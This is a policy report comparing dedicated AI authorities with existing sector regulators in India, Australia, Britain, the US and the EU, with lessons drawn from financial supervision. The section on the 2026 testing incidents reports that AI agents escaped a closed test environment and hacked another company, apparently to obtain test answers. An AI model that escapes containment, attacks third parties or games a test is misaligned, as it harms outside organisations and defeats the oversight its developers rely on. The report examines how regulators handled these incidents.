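India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, drafted by experts, in November 2025. The guidelines say that existing laws can handle many of the risks and that India does not need a separate AI law for now. They leave enforcement to bodies such as the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises lenders. They propose a coordinating AI Governance Group drawn from ministries and regulators, advised by a committee of technical and policy experts. An AI Safety Institute would test systems and support the regulators.

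When India's government approved its national AI programme in 2024, it set aside about ₹10,372 crore (₹103.7 billion) over five years, largely for computing power, start-ups and research. It allocated ₹20.46 crore, or about 0.2%, to safe and trusted AI. India also spends on overseeing AI through regulators' own budgets, but ₹20.46 crore is a small sum for supplying a country's regulators with expertise.

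One of the existing laws was also barely in operation. India passed a data protection act in 2023 but issued the detailed rules only in November 2025, and it gave companies 18 months before most of the duties would apply. In India, the rejected loan applicant could have turned to a banking regulator, but not yet to a data protection regulator with its full powers. The government has acted faster on online content. In February 2026, without needing a new agency, it amended rules under its information technology law to make platforms label AI-generated material and remove unlawful content much sooner after an official order.

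Australia also chose to build on existing laws and regulators in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan left out the ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight, that the government had proposed in September 2024. The government also promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, which would monitor and test AI systems and advise regulators on where the law falls short.

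In 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial firms' conduct, examined 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. The regulator could collect this information because it licenses the firms, and could interpret it because it knows their business. This is very much the kind of oversight the ministers in Chapel Hill had in mind. But the regulator did not choose the firms at random, so the result can't be used to estimate the rate across the industry.

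Australia's online safety regulator has also enforced existing law. In September 2025 it won a court order requiring a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of several women, under a law that covers intimate images however they are made. An official review that year found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products about as well as buyers of other goods. Privacy law is weaker because it exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, which could include a small start-up selling a powerful AI tool.

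### How well equipped are the regulators?

There is too little research on regulators' AI skills. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a British study from 2022, interviewed regulators, who reported difficulty recruiting and keeping specialists. It proposed a shared pool of AI experts. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summarises research that combined in-depth interviews at large, medium and small regulators with a pilot survey. Regulators of every size reported significant gaps. The most prominent gap was organisational. A regulator might employ someone who understood AI but have no established way to spread that knowledge or use it in everyday work.

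Interviews and a pilot can identify problems but cannot show how common they are. Regulators were also describing their own needs, so they may have overstated how much more money they needed. The findings predate most of today's AI agents, which probably haven't made regulators' work easier.

Testimony from February 2026 suggests that regulators' resources are very uneven. Ofcom told the human rights committee that it has the resources to keep up, with about 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, who may be included in the 100. The EHRC has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut over ten years, during which the EHRC also took on new duties.

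The government had promised to discuss future AI needs with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC. The EHRC had already said, when the white paper gave regulators their five principles, that it would need more money to apply them and had received none, according to Local Government Lawyer.

In *Governance of AI* (2024), a House of Commons committee said the success of the British approach would depend on regulators' powers, coordination and resourcing. Powers and resourcing are separate problems, because fixing one does not help with the other.

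Stephenson said the EHRC's difficulty in tackling discrimination was more a lack of capacity than of powers, since it can already demand the data behind a system that seems biased. With more money, she would look at areas such as social security. She cited the tax authority's use of data to find people who had left the country but still claimed child benefit. In 63% of the cases it flagged, the people had not left permanently. Some had come home across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, and the system had no record of their return. A larger EHRC could investigate a system like this under existing law.

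The FCA lacks the power to oversee the supplier of the scoring tool, because the supplier lends no money and sells no financial service. Hiring more AI engineers would not change this. Ofcom likewise has no authority over a chatbot outside the Online Safety Act. Some of these limits are deliberate. Breeze noted that Parliament decided not to let Ofcom regulate content that is legal but harmful to adults, such as most misinformation, and the arrival of AI-generated misinformation does not by itself show that Parliament was wrong.

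In other cases the power exists but nobody has used it. The Treasury could have designated a critical third party at any time after the regime came into force, without a new law or agency. UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025) lists official responses to the Treasury Committee in April 2026, three months after the MPs complained about the delay. A new regulator with the same power could be just as slow to use it.

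A new agency could temporarily worsen the staff shortage, since it would recruit from the same small group of specialists that Ofcom and the ICO already compete for. The common pool proposed in 2022 would avoid this, and the institutes in Britain, Japan, India and Australia could provide something similar if governments let regulators use their staff. The EHRC would then have access to engineers it cannot afford to hire. Parliament would still have to change the law to give the FCA power over the company that built the loan tool.

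## What can a dedicated AI authority do that existing regulators cannot?

A dedicated AI authority can supervise the company that develops a model, whoever its customers are and whatever they use the model for. Most existing regulators cannot do this unless a legislature gives them new powers. Supporters also expect a dedicated authority to pool scarce experts, give the public one body to hold responsible, and treat similar risks alike in every sector. Governments can get a good part of those benefits in other ways, and creating a new body has drawbacks.

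### Early designs

Legal scholars were designing AI agencies years before ChatGPT, and they disagreed about how much power to give them.

The law professor Ryan Calo proposed the most modest version of a dedicated authority in 2014. His Brookings paper, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, opens with Toyota cars that customers said had accelerated on their own. The US road safety regulator could not analyze the software itself, so it asked NASA engineers, who found no electronic cause. Calo doubted that NASA could keep doing this as cars, drones and trading programs became more complex. He wanted a small commission of engineers and lawyers to advise other agencies, legislatures and courts. He thought a general enforcement regime would be "highly undesirable" so early in the technology's life.

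In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) expected criminal law and lawsuits to be inadequate for regulating complex algorithms. He proposed an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, that would have to approve certain new kinds of algorithm before companies could sell them.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) falls between these two. It proposes an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Companies would have limited liability for harm caused by certified systems, but would have to pay for harm caused by uncertified ones even if they had not been careless. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead assigns certification to private bodies under government oversight. Developers who opted in would be protected from lawsuits over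 their customers' misuse.

All of these scholars wanted to bring specialists together in one place, but only Tutt would let those specialists keep a product off the market. Giving an existing regulator the powers Tutt proposed would change much more than creating a new body with the powers Calo proposed.

### Reach over developers

The best argument for a dedicated authority is that developers of general-purpose models belong to no sector. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 study, collected the legal and policy instruments that 20 jurisdictions apply to general-purpose AI and found that about a quarter are sectoral. Sectoral instruments rely on a regulator's existing relationship with a company, so they reach only as far as that relationship does. For example, a banking supervisor can tell a bank how to use a chatbot because the bank needs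 a licence, but the chatbot's developer doesn't need one.

Suppose hospitals, banks and water companies all use the same model, and somebody finds a way to make it reveal confidential records. The three sector regulators could order hundreds of organisations to stop using the model or work around the fault, but they normally could not order the developer to fix it once for everyone. Problems like this are one reason to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its particular uses, an approach that *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) sets out to develop.

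Opponents of a new agency can reply that existing regulators lack only a legal power, which a legislature can give to any of them. Britain lets the Treasury bring important technology suppliers under the financial regulators, and New York is putting its frontier AI office inside a financial regulator. This is a good reply to the case for a separate organisation, but a weaker one to the case for a dedicated function. The chosen regulator would have to hire AI specialists, write rules for developers and inspect companies it had never dealt with, which would amount to setting up an AI authority inside it.

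Opponents could also argue for leaving developers to the courts. Liability works for losses a company can afford. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Thomas points out that a developer responsible for a catastrophe probably could not pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter the largest risks. A regulator can act before the harm occurs if it knows what to look for.

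### Expertise, accountability and consistency

Nevada's first law on driverless cars, passed in 2011, shows what can happen when officials lack technical expertise. Calo recounts that legislators defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence replaced a human operator. Many ordinary cars already had features that took over from the driver, such as automatic braking, so they would have fit the definition and faced heavy obligations. The state had to repeal the definition and write another. One knowledgeable engineer could have prevented this, and a central body would let many regulators consult the same engineer.

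But a regulator also needs to understand the field in which AI is used. An engineer may know how a model produces a diagnosis without knowing which wrong diagnoses are dangerous. Moving staff from a medicines agency to an AI authority could gain knowledge of AI but lose knowledge of medicine.

Some evidence suggests that existing bodies can influence AI companies with modest tools. In the study of twenty jurisdictions, an expert on Chilean regulation said the national consumer agency had recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. The expert also thought that sector authorities could keep pace with the technology better than a legislature, though relying on them would be somewhat less democratic. This is one person's account of one success, and the expert compared regulators with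 legislators, who would be just as slow to instruct an AI authority.

One argument for a dedicated authority is that no agency is accountable when several share responsibility for AI. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, CNN's Hadas Gold reports that the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the national cyber director all have a part in overseeing AI in Washington. A policy expert close to the administration's discussions told her the arrangement was "somewhat of a mess". With a single authority, legislators would at least know whom to summon after a failure.

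They might still have to summon several people, because if a hospital's AI tool sent a seriously ill patient home, the hospital, the medical device regulator and the AI authority could each blame the others. A clear division of responsibilities would help more than a new organisation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring countries' policies, gives a policy a low score if it relies on existing bodies without clearly expanding their mandates or resources. But a policy can get full marks by giving a specific existing body a well-defined job. The scheme reflects its designers' view of good policy and does not test whether countries with higher scores suffer fewer harms.

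Supporters also want consistency, so that a developer does not face five definitions of an "AI system" and five forms for reporting the same fault. Sharing definitions, test methods and incident reports is sensible, but sharing safety standards would be a mistake. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommendation could be fatal in a drug dose, so a single standard would probably be too strict for films or too lenient for drugs.

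Research on overlapping agencies suggests that regulators can also achieve consistency by coordinating. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that overlap is common in American government, and that legislators often cannot remove it by giving everything to one agency. They recommended duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies and jointly written rules. Overlap can be useful, because one agency may notice what another has missed. But agencies can coordinate only the powers they already have, so five regulators that each lack the power to inspect a developer cannot gain it by agreement among themselves.

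### What a new body costs

Any legislature that creates an AI authority has to decide where the authority's responsibilities end. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, notes that existing agencies would probably have to hand over some of their work or set up ways to share it. Expertise in the field is lost when work is handed over, while sharing it risks duplicated rules, with a company filing the same documents twice and perhaps getting two different answers.

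The usual compromise is for the AI authority to oversee the model and the sector regulator to oversee its use. This is probably the best available boundary, but some products fall on both sides of it. If a hospital further trains a general-purpose model on its own records, and the resulting model underestimates pain in elderly patients, the fault could come from the original model, the hospital's records or the way the two interact. Both regulators would need to investigate before they could tell which of them should handle the case.

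New agencies also take time to set up, which is a drawback when AI changes so quickly. After the financial crisis, the US Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over consumer protection work from several agencies. Congress passed the law in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later. It could not begin supervising many lenders outside banking until it had a director in January 2012, eighteen months after the law passed.

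Existing institutions can be slow too. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of American policy, reports that the government missed its own deadline for a framework to govern frontier models, even though the framework required no new agency. The British Treasury also delayed using its power over technology suppliers. A fair comparison sets the time needed to build an authority against the time existing bodies actually take to act.

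CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has fared badly in Washington's disputes over authority. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements for early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request, Gold reports. It was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies. Some officials wanted the National Security Agency to take over testing, while others thought only CAISI had suitable staff.

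Opponents of a dedicated authority can say this episode shows that a specialised body gave the departments one more thing to fight over. Supporters can say that CAISI was vulnerable because Congress had given it no firm mandate, and that most of its rivals were old departments that would have competed anyway. The supporters' reading is more convincing, but it supports only an authority backed by statute, because one created by executive order could be sidelined in the same way.

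The most serious of these objections is that the regulated companies could capture the authority. A banking supervisor deals with many firms that want different things, whereas an authority for frontier models might oversee a dozen, each rich and politically influential. Thomas accepts that such a small membership concentrates power, but thinks the public could watch a dozen companies more closely than the 3,000 or so stockbrokers that America's self-regulatory body for the industry oversees.

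An authority can also be weak without being corrupt. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that approval before release could turn into "check-box certification" and distract from enforcing existing law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that a government might be tempted to preserve or create bottlenecks in AI development because they are convenient to regulate. That could keep the industry concentrated and make regulatory capture easier.

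A dedicated AI authority could also be captured through its staff, because few people understand frontier models and many of them work for developers. Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on California's AI law, illustrates the problem. Since working on it, one of the writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives AI incident reports, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest that the report was biased, but they do mean that any competent authority will hire people who have worked, or will soon work, for the companies it oversees. An existing regulator that hired the same specialists would have the same problem, but its other departments would depend on them less.

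### What financial supervision can teach

The best evidence from another field comes from finance, because governments have tried both arrangements there. Some have separate supervisors for banks, insurers and securities firms, while others have merged them into one.

In *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (2006), International Monetary Fund economists Martin Čihák and Richard Podpiera compared countries using assessments of how well their financial supervisors met international standards. After allowing for economic development, they found that fully merged supervision was associated with higher quality in insurance and securities, and with more consistent quality across sectors. They did not find a significant reduction in staff. These findings support the argument that merging makes supervision more consistent, but give little reason to expect that pooling experts will let a government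 manage with fewer of them.

In *A Cross-Country Analysis of the Bank Supervisory Framework and Bank Performance* (2003), James Barth and colleagues used data on more than 2,300 banks in 55 countries to examine whether the structure of supervision affected bank profits. They considered how many bodies supervised banks, whether those bodies also covered other financial firms, and how independent they were. These features had at most a weak influence on profits. But profit is a poor measure of good supervision, since a lax supervisor may help banks make more money for a while.

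Both studies compare countries that differ in many ways besides their supervisors. Governments that merged their supervisors may already have taken supervision more seriously, so the merger may not have caused the better scores.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, compares state and federal supervisors in the United States, who take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule and under the same rules. The federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state supervisors. Common rules therefore don't guarantee common treatment, and five sector regulators could well apply the same AI standard differently. However, the study does not show that a single supervisor would be better. If the only supervisor had been the lenient one, nobody would have corrected its ratings.

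Both sides can cite failures in financial regulation. The American insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008 because of its derivatives business. The group as a whole was supervised by a federal agency that specialised in savings banks and had the job because AIG owned one. The agency had authority over the group but was poorly equipped to understand the danger. Britain had merged its financial supervisors into a single Financial Services Authority, which also failed to prevent a banking crisis, and the government split it in two in 2013.

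The comparison applies only partly to AI. The financial studies are about merging existing supervisors. They are therefore relevant to plans to move medical or banking AI into a central authority, and they give no reason to expect large gains from that. A merger in AI would probably lose more field knowledge, because banks and insurers have far more in common than a medical scanner and a self-driving car. None of the studies tests the creation of a supervisor for companies that have none, which is the main case for an AI authority. AIG is the closest parallel there, and it is a reason not to assign frontier developers to whichever regulator happens to have a legal connection to them.

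### The 2026 testing incidents

The incidents of summer 2026 tested these arguments. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. No one had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and Google among the other developers whose models carried out such hacks.

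Several public bodies had some authority over these developers, but each ran into an obstacle.

| Body | What it could use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US federal prosecutors | The criminal law against hacking | They must prove that the intrusion was knowing or intentional |
| US cybersecurity and intelligence agencies | Guidance on securing tests | Developers can ignore it |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Mandatory incident reports | The OpenAI incident did not meet the threshold |
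| European Commission | Demands for information, and fines of up to 3% of yearly sales | The law exempts research, which may include internal tests |

Prosecutors can seek the harshest penalties, but the hacking law fits AI agents poorly. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI would read like a confession if they said "employee" instead of "agent". But the agents were not employees, and a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit told CyberScoop that he would not rely on the current hacking law. Another lawyer thought companies would find it harder to defend themselves by claiming surprise if such intrusions kept happening. Some experts suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator, could treat the intrusions as an unfair business practice.

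In October, federal agencies published guidance on how to secure test environments, which also recommended independent testing. The voluntary guidance was the government's most detailed advice on the subject, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

California is the most instructive case because it had a law on frontier AI and an existing office to receive reports. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The law lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. To fall into the remaining category, a model must satisfy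 all of these conditions:

- It uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents arguably met the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that they met the third, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. New York and Illinois use the same definition in their laws. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary.

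A new agency applying this law would have received no report either. California's problem was a narrow definition, and nobody had the power to widen it quickly. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving regulators limited authority to adjust the reporting rules, and powers to investigate. A legislature could give these powers to the emergency office or to a new body.

California has so far chosen to work through its existing agencies. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered them to draft safety rules, including a "kill switch" for AI systems that had been part of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, the state published its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law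 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

The British government was looking into the breach by the day after OpenAI disclosed it (Koopman, 2026, *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack*). But the government depended on OpenAI's cooperation, which may help explain why it later sought powers to inspect foreign AI companies.

The European Commission has gone furthest, through its AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission asked, among other things, whether developers test models in environments that the models cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that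 formal investigations could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the law extends that far.

A dedicated authority might not have prevented the first break-in. To do so, it would have needed the power to inspect tests of unreleased models and a standard for judging whether the test environment was secure. Gold notes that laboratories handling viruses or radioactive material have established safety protocols, while AI testing had no equivalent. An authority could have written such protocols, but before July few regulators would have made them a priority.

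A dedicated authority could have been more useful soon after the breach. If OpenAI had been legally required to report it promptly and confidentially, the authority could have warned other developers to check their own tests. It could also have demanded answers to questions that Arnold and Llerena list, such as how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. Companies that volunteer such details currently invite more scrutiny than those that stay silent, and a legal duty to report would remove that disadvantage.

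Europe's record is a reason for modest expectations of a dedicated AI authority. Nearly five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had sent only information requests, partly because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) had already warned in March that the EU's division of enforcement, reliance on industry self-regulation and level of funding can be ill-suited to AI agents. The case supports a body with legal reach over developers, which Europe has, and a mandate that clearly includes internal testing, which it may lack.

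### A shared technical unit or an office with powers

Governments that do not want a standalone regulator have two main alternatives. They can set up a central technical unit to help sector regulators, or put an AI office with its own powers inside an existing regulator.

The technical unit is a modern version of Calo's commission. It would test models, lend engineers to regulators and explain new risks. Several institutes already do some of this, on very different scales. Gold reports that CAISI has a staff of about 30 and a budget of less than $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has about three times as many people and a much larger budget.

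A technical unit gives existing regulators more skill but no new powers. It could, for example, lend Britain's equality regulator an engineer to find out why a bank's scoring tool rejected a loan applicant. But if the answer lay in the supplier's training data, the engineer could only ask for that data.

Calo accepted that existing scientific bodies could hold the expertise, but thought that spreading it across several of them would make less and less sense as robotics grew in importance. He also hoped that his proposed commission might one day become the core of an agency that could "coordinate and regulate the technology in earnest". That hope gives opponents of new agencies a reason to be suspicious even of advisory bodies. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cited "bureaucratic precedents" against his plan, even though the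 commission would have had no enforcement powers. A legislature can reduce the risk of an advisory body becoming a regulator by requiring a new statute before that body makes any rules.

An AI office inside a regulator can have the legal authority that a technical unit lacks, and it should be ready sooner than a standalone agency. If the United States had had such an office in July, with power over frontier developers, the office could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its records.

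An AI office's strengths and weaknesses depend partly on which agency hosts it. A data protection authority is used to dealing with technology companies but may see every problem as one of privacy. A cybersecurity agency would have understood the summer's break-ins but would be less help with a model that encourages self-harm. A ministry that promotes the AI industry has contacts there but also a reason to go easy on it. Any host's leaders could move the office's staff and money to more familiar work when budgets are tight. A legislature can guard against that by giving the office a separate budget and requiring it to report directly to the legislature.

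| What is missing | Technical unit | AI office inside a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers for sector regulators | Supplies them | Helps if its staff have time for other regulators |
| Power over model developers | Does not supply it, unless a law gives it access | Supplies it, if its law covers developers |
| Knowledge of each field | Leaves it with sector regulators | Leaves it there too, if the office keeps to developers |
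| Protection from political rivals | Weak without a statute | Stronger, but depends on the host |

A government whose regulators have adequate laws but too few engineers should start with the technical unit, which is cheaper and takes nothing away from existing regulators. If no regulator has the power to investigate a frontier developer, the office is the better choice, because more engineers will not be enough. Many governments have both problems, and the two bodies can work together. In the approach that Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify", companies design their own safeguards and public bodies check their claims. The office could require a developer to open its tests to inspection by the technical unit.

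AI offices would also have to share what they found with other regulators. If an office discovers that a model can break into hospital networks, the health regulator needs to know before a hospital buys the model. Arnold and Llerena note that some American state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

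## What does it mean for the European Union and its members?

The European Union can keep its AI Act, its AI Office and its national AI authorities without going back on anything it endorsed in Chapel Hill. But parts of the Act fit poorly with the Carolina Principles, especially the ministers' advice not to duplicate existing protections. No other G20 member has AI-specific oversight as developed as the EU's. Germany, France and Italy are also G20 members in their own right and apply the same law, so a conflict between the Act and the Principles would involve four G20 members.

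### Who enforces the AI Act?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems (the products people use, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants). The European Commission supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most of the systems. Marcelin (2026) calls this a "hybrid enforcement model" in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament.

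The Commission oversees general-purpose models through the AI Office. Every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. These developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of these advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but they do not need its approval to release one.

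The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents and evaluate models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is legally a request, but a developer that refuses can be fined.

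The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be only €3 million.

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in late July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Together, these two teams are more than twice the size of CAISI, the American testing body, and they have legal powers that CAISI lacks. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, described another 38 people as a team the EU had already rolled out, but Soares specifies that the Commission has only proposed these posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI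 Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also forecasts about 40 new positions during 2027. If the posts are funded, around 110 people will do this work for the whole EU.

The AI Board is the member states' advisory council, and one of their representatives chairs it. According to the European Commission's *Article 65*, the AI Office acts as the Board's secretariat but cannot vote. The Board also helps national authorities coordinate, partly through a standing group on market surveillance. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, appointed by the Commission in June, gives technical advice.

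Each country must name at least one *market surveillance authority*, which checks AI systems already on sale and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. It must also name a *notifying authority*, which approves the independent bodies that assess some products before sale. Most of the two authorities' work will concern *high-risk* systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

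| What needs supervision | Who supervises it | When the main duties apply | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | AI Office | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office | 2 August 2026, for telling users that it is AI | 3% or €15 million |
| Hiring tool from another company | National market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 | 3% or €15 million |
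| Credit scoring at a bank | Usually the national financial supervisor | 2 December 2027 | 3% or €15 million |
| High-risk AI in a medical device | Usually the medical device regulator | 2 August 2028 | 3% or €15 million |
| Banned practices, such as manipulative systems | AI Office or a national authority, depending on the system | 2 February 2025 for most bans | 7% or €35 million |

The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies, and the lower for small and medium-sized companies that break the rules on AI systems.

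### Existing regulators keep much of the work

The AI Act leaves AI in medicine and banking with existing regulators by default. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority that already oversees a type of product, such as medical devices or lifts, normally oversees the high-risk AI in it too. Financial supervisors cover AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, cover high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts. A government can choose a different authority for products or finance, but it must then ensure that this authority and the usual one coordinate.

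The AI Office has even less of a role in regulating cars and aircraft. Almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products, according to the legal text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Instead, the EU has to write AI requirements into its car and aviation laws, and the existing authorities will apply them.

The Act does give these regulators new power over suppliers. British regulators could hardly reach the supplier of the loan-scoring tool, but in an EU country that supplier would have legal duties of its own. The financial supervisor could demand the tool's training data, and also its source code if other evidence had proved insufficient and the supervisor needed the code to check compliance.

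But loan applicants do not have this protection yet. The duties start in December 2027, and a tool already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

Germany, France and Italy have all turned mainly to bodies they already had:

| Country | Main bodies | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms and energy, leads, and BaFin covers finance | The cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 |
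| France | The consumer protection and fraud authority (DGCCRF) coordinates, while the data protection authority (CNIL), the media regulator (Arcom) and the financial supervisor (ACPR) cover their own fields | The government published its plan in September 2025 |
| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the market, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) is the notifying authority, and the financial supervisors keep their sector | Law 132 of 2025 has been in force since October 2025 |

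At the dates shown, the German bill and the French plan still needed parliamentary approval, and details may have changed since. Italy already had a law, but it gave the government another year to issue decrees on the authorities' powers and on penalties. Compliance Kit's *Market Surveillance (EU AI Act)*, a guide for companies, also lists a role for Germany's federal data protection commissioner.

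A country can use an existing agency and still create a new AI unit. The German bill would set up a centre for coordination and AI expertise inside the Federal Network Agency, which has until now dealt mostly with phone networks and power grids. Under France's plan, two existing technical services, one for cybersecurity and one for analysing digital platforms, would lend specialists to the regulators.

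The Act would also have allowed these countries to create new agencies. Spain set up a dedicated one, AESIA, in 2023. Countries must make sure somebody does the work, but the Act leaves them largely free to decide who.

The system has been slow to set up, even though it relies on existing bodies. Many of these bodies had existed for decades, but governments took a long time to give them the job. Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin found only eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of national contact points.

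### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, three days after its official publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments gave the AI Office more to supervise but postponed many of the duties that national regulators are supposed to enforce.

Since 2 August the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this responsibility to systems and models from different companies in the same corporate group, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

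Legislators made exceptions where another body already supervises the field. The AI Office's responsibility for a company's own systems excludes AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by banks, police and border authorities. If a developer put its own model into a medical device, the medical regulator would still supervise the device, while the AI Office would supervise the model.

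For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can order a company to give access to a system and explain how it works. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A company with sales of €10 billion a year takes in about €27.4 million a day, so it could pay nearly €1.4 million for each day it refused.

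These powers have limits. The Office needs a judge's permission for an inspection if national law requires it, and companies can challenge the Office's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice. The leading American developers do most of their research outside the EU, where the Office's inspectors cannot enter buildings. The new powers also apply to AI systems rather than to the models they run on, although investigators may find the two hard to separate in a chatbot.

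The AI Office has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported on a draft under which any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years.

The postponement moves the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

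They also moved machinery closer to the model for cars and aircraft. Existing machinery authorities will supervise AI in industrial machines under machinery law, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. In other product sectors, the Commission can lift individual AI Act requirements where sector law already provides equal protection.

The Carolina Principles cannot have caused the amendments, which were settled before Chapel Hill. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted them on 29 June 2026.

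### What the Commission did and said around the meeting

On 1 September, as the Chapel Hill meeting opened, the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before possible formal investigations.

The requests were already a week old, though their timing looked deliberate. The AI Office had sent them on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them two days later.

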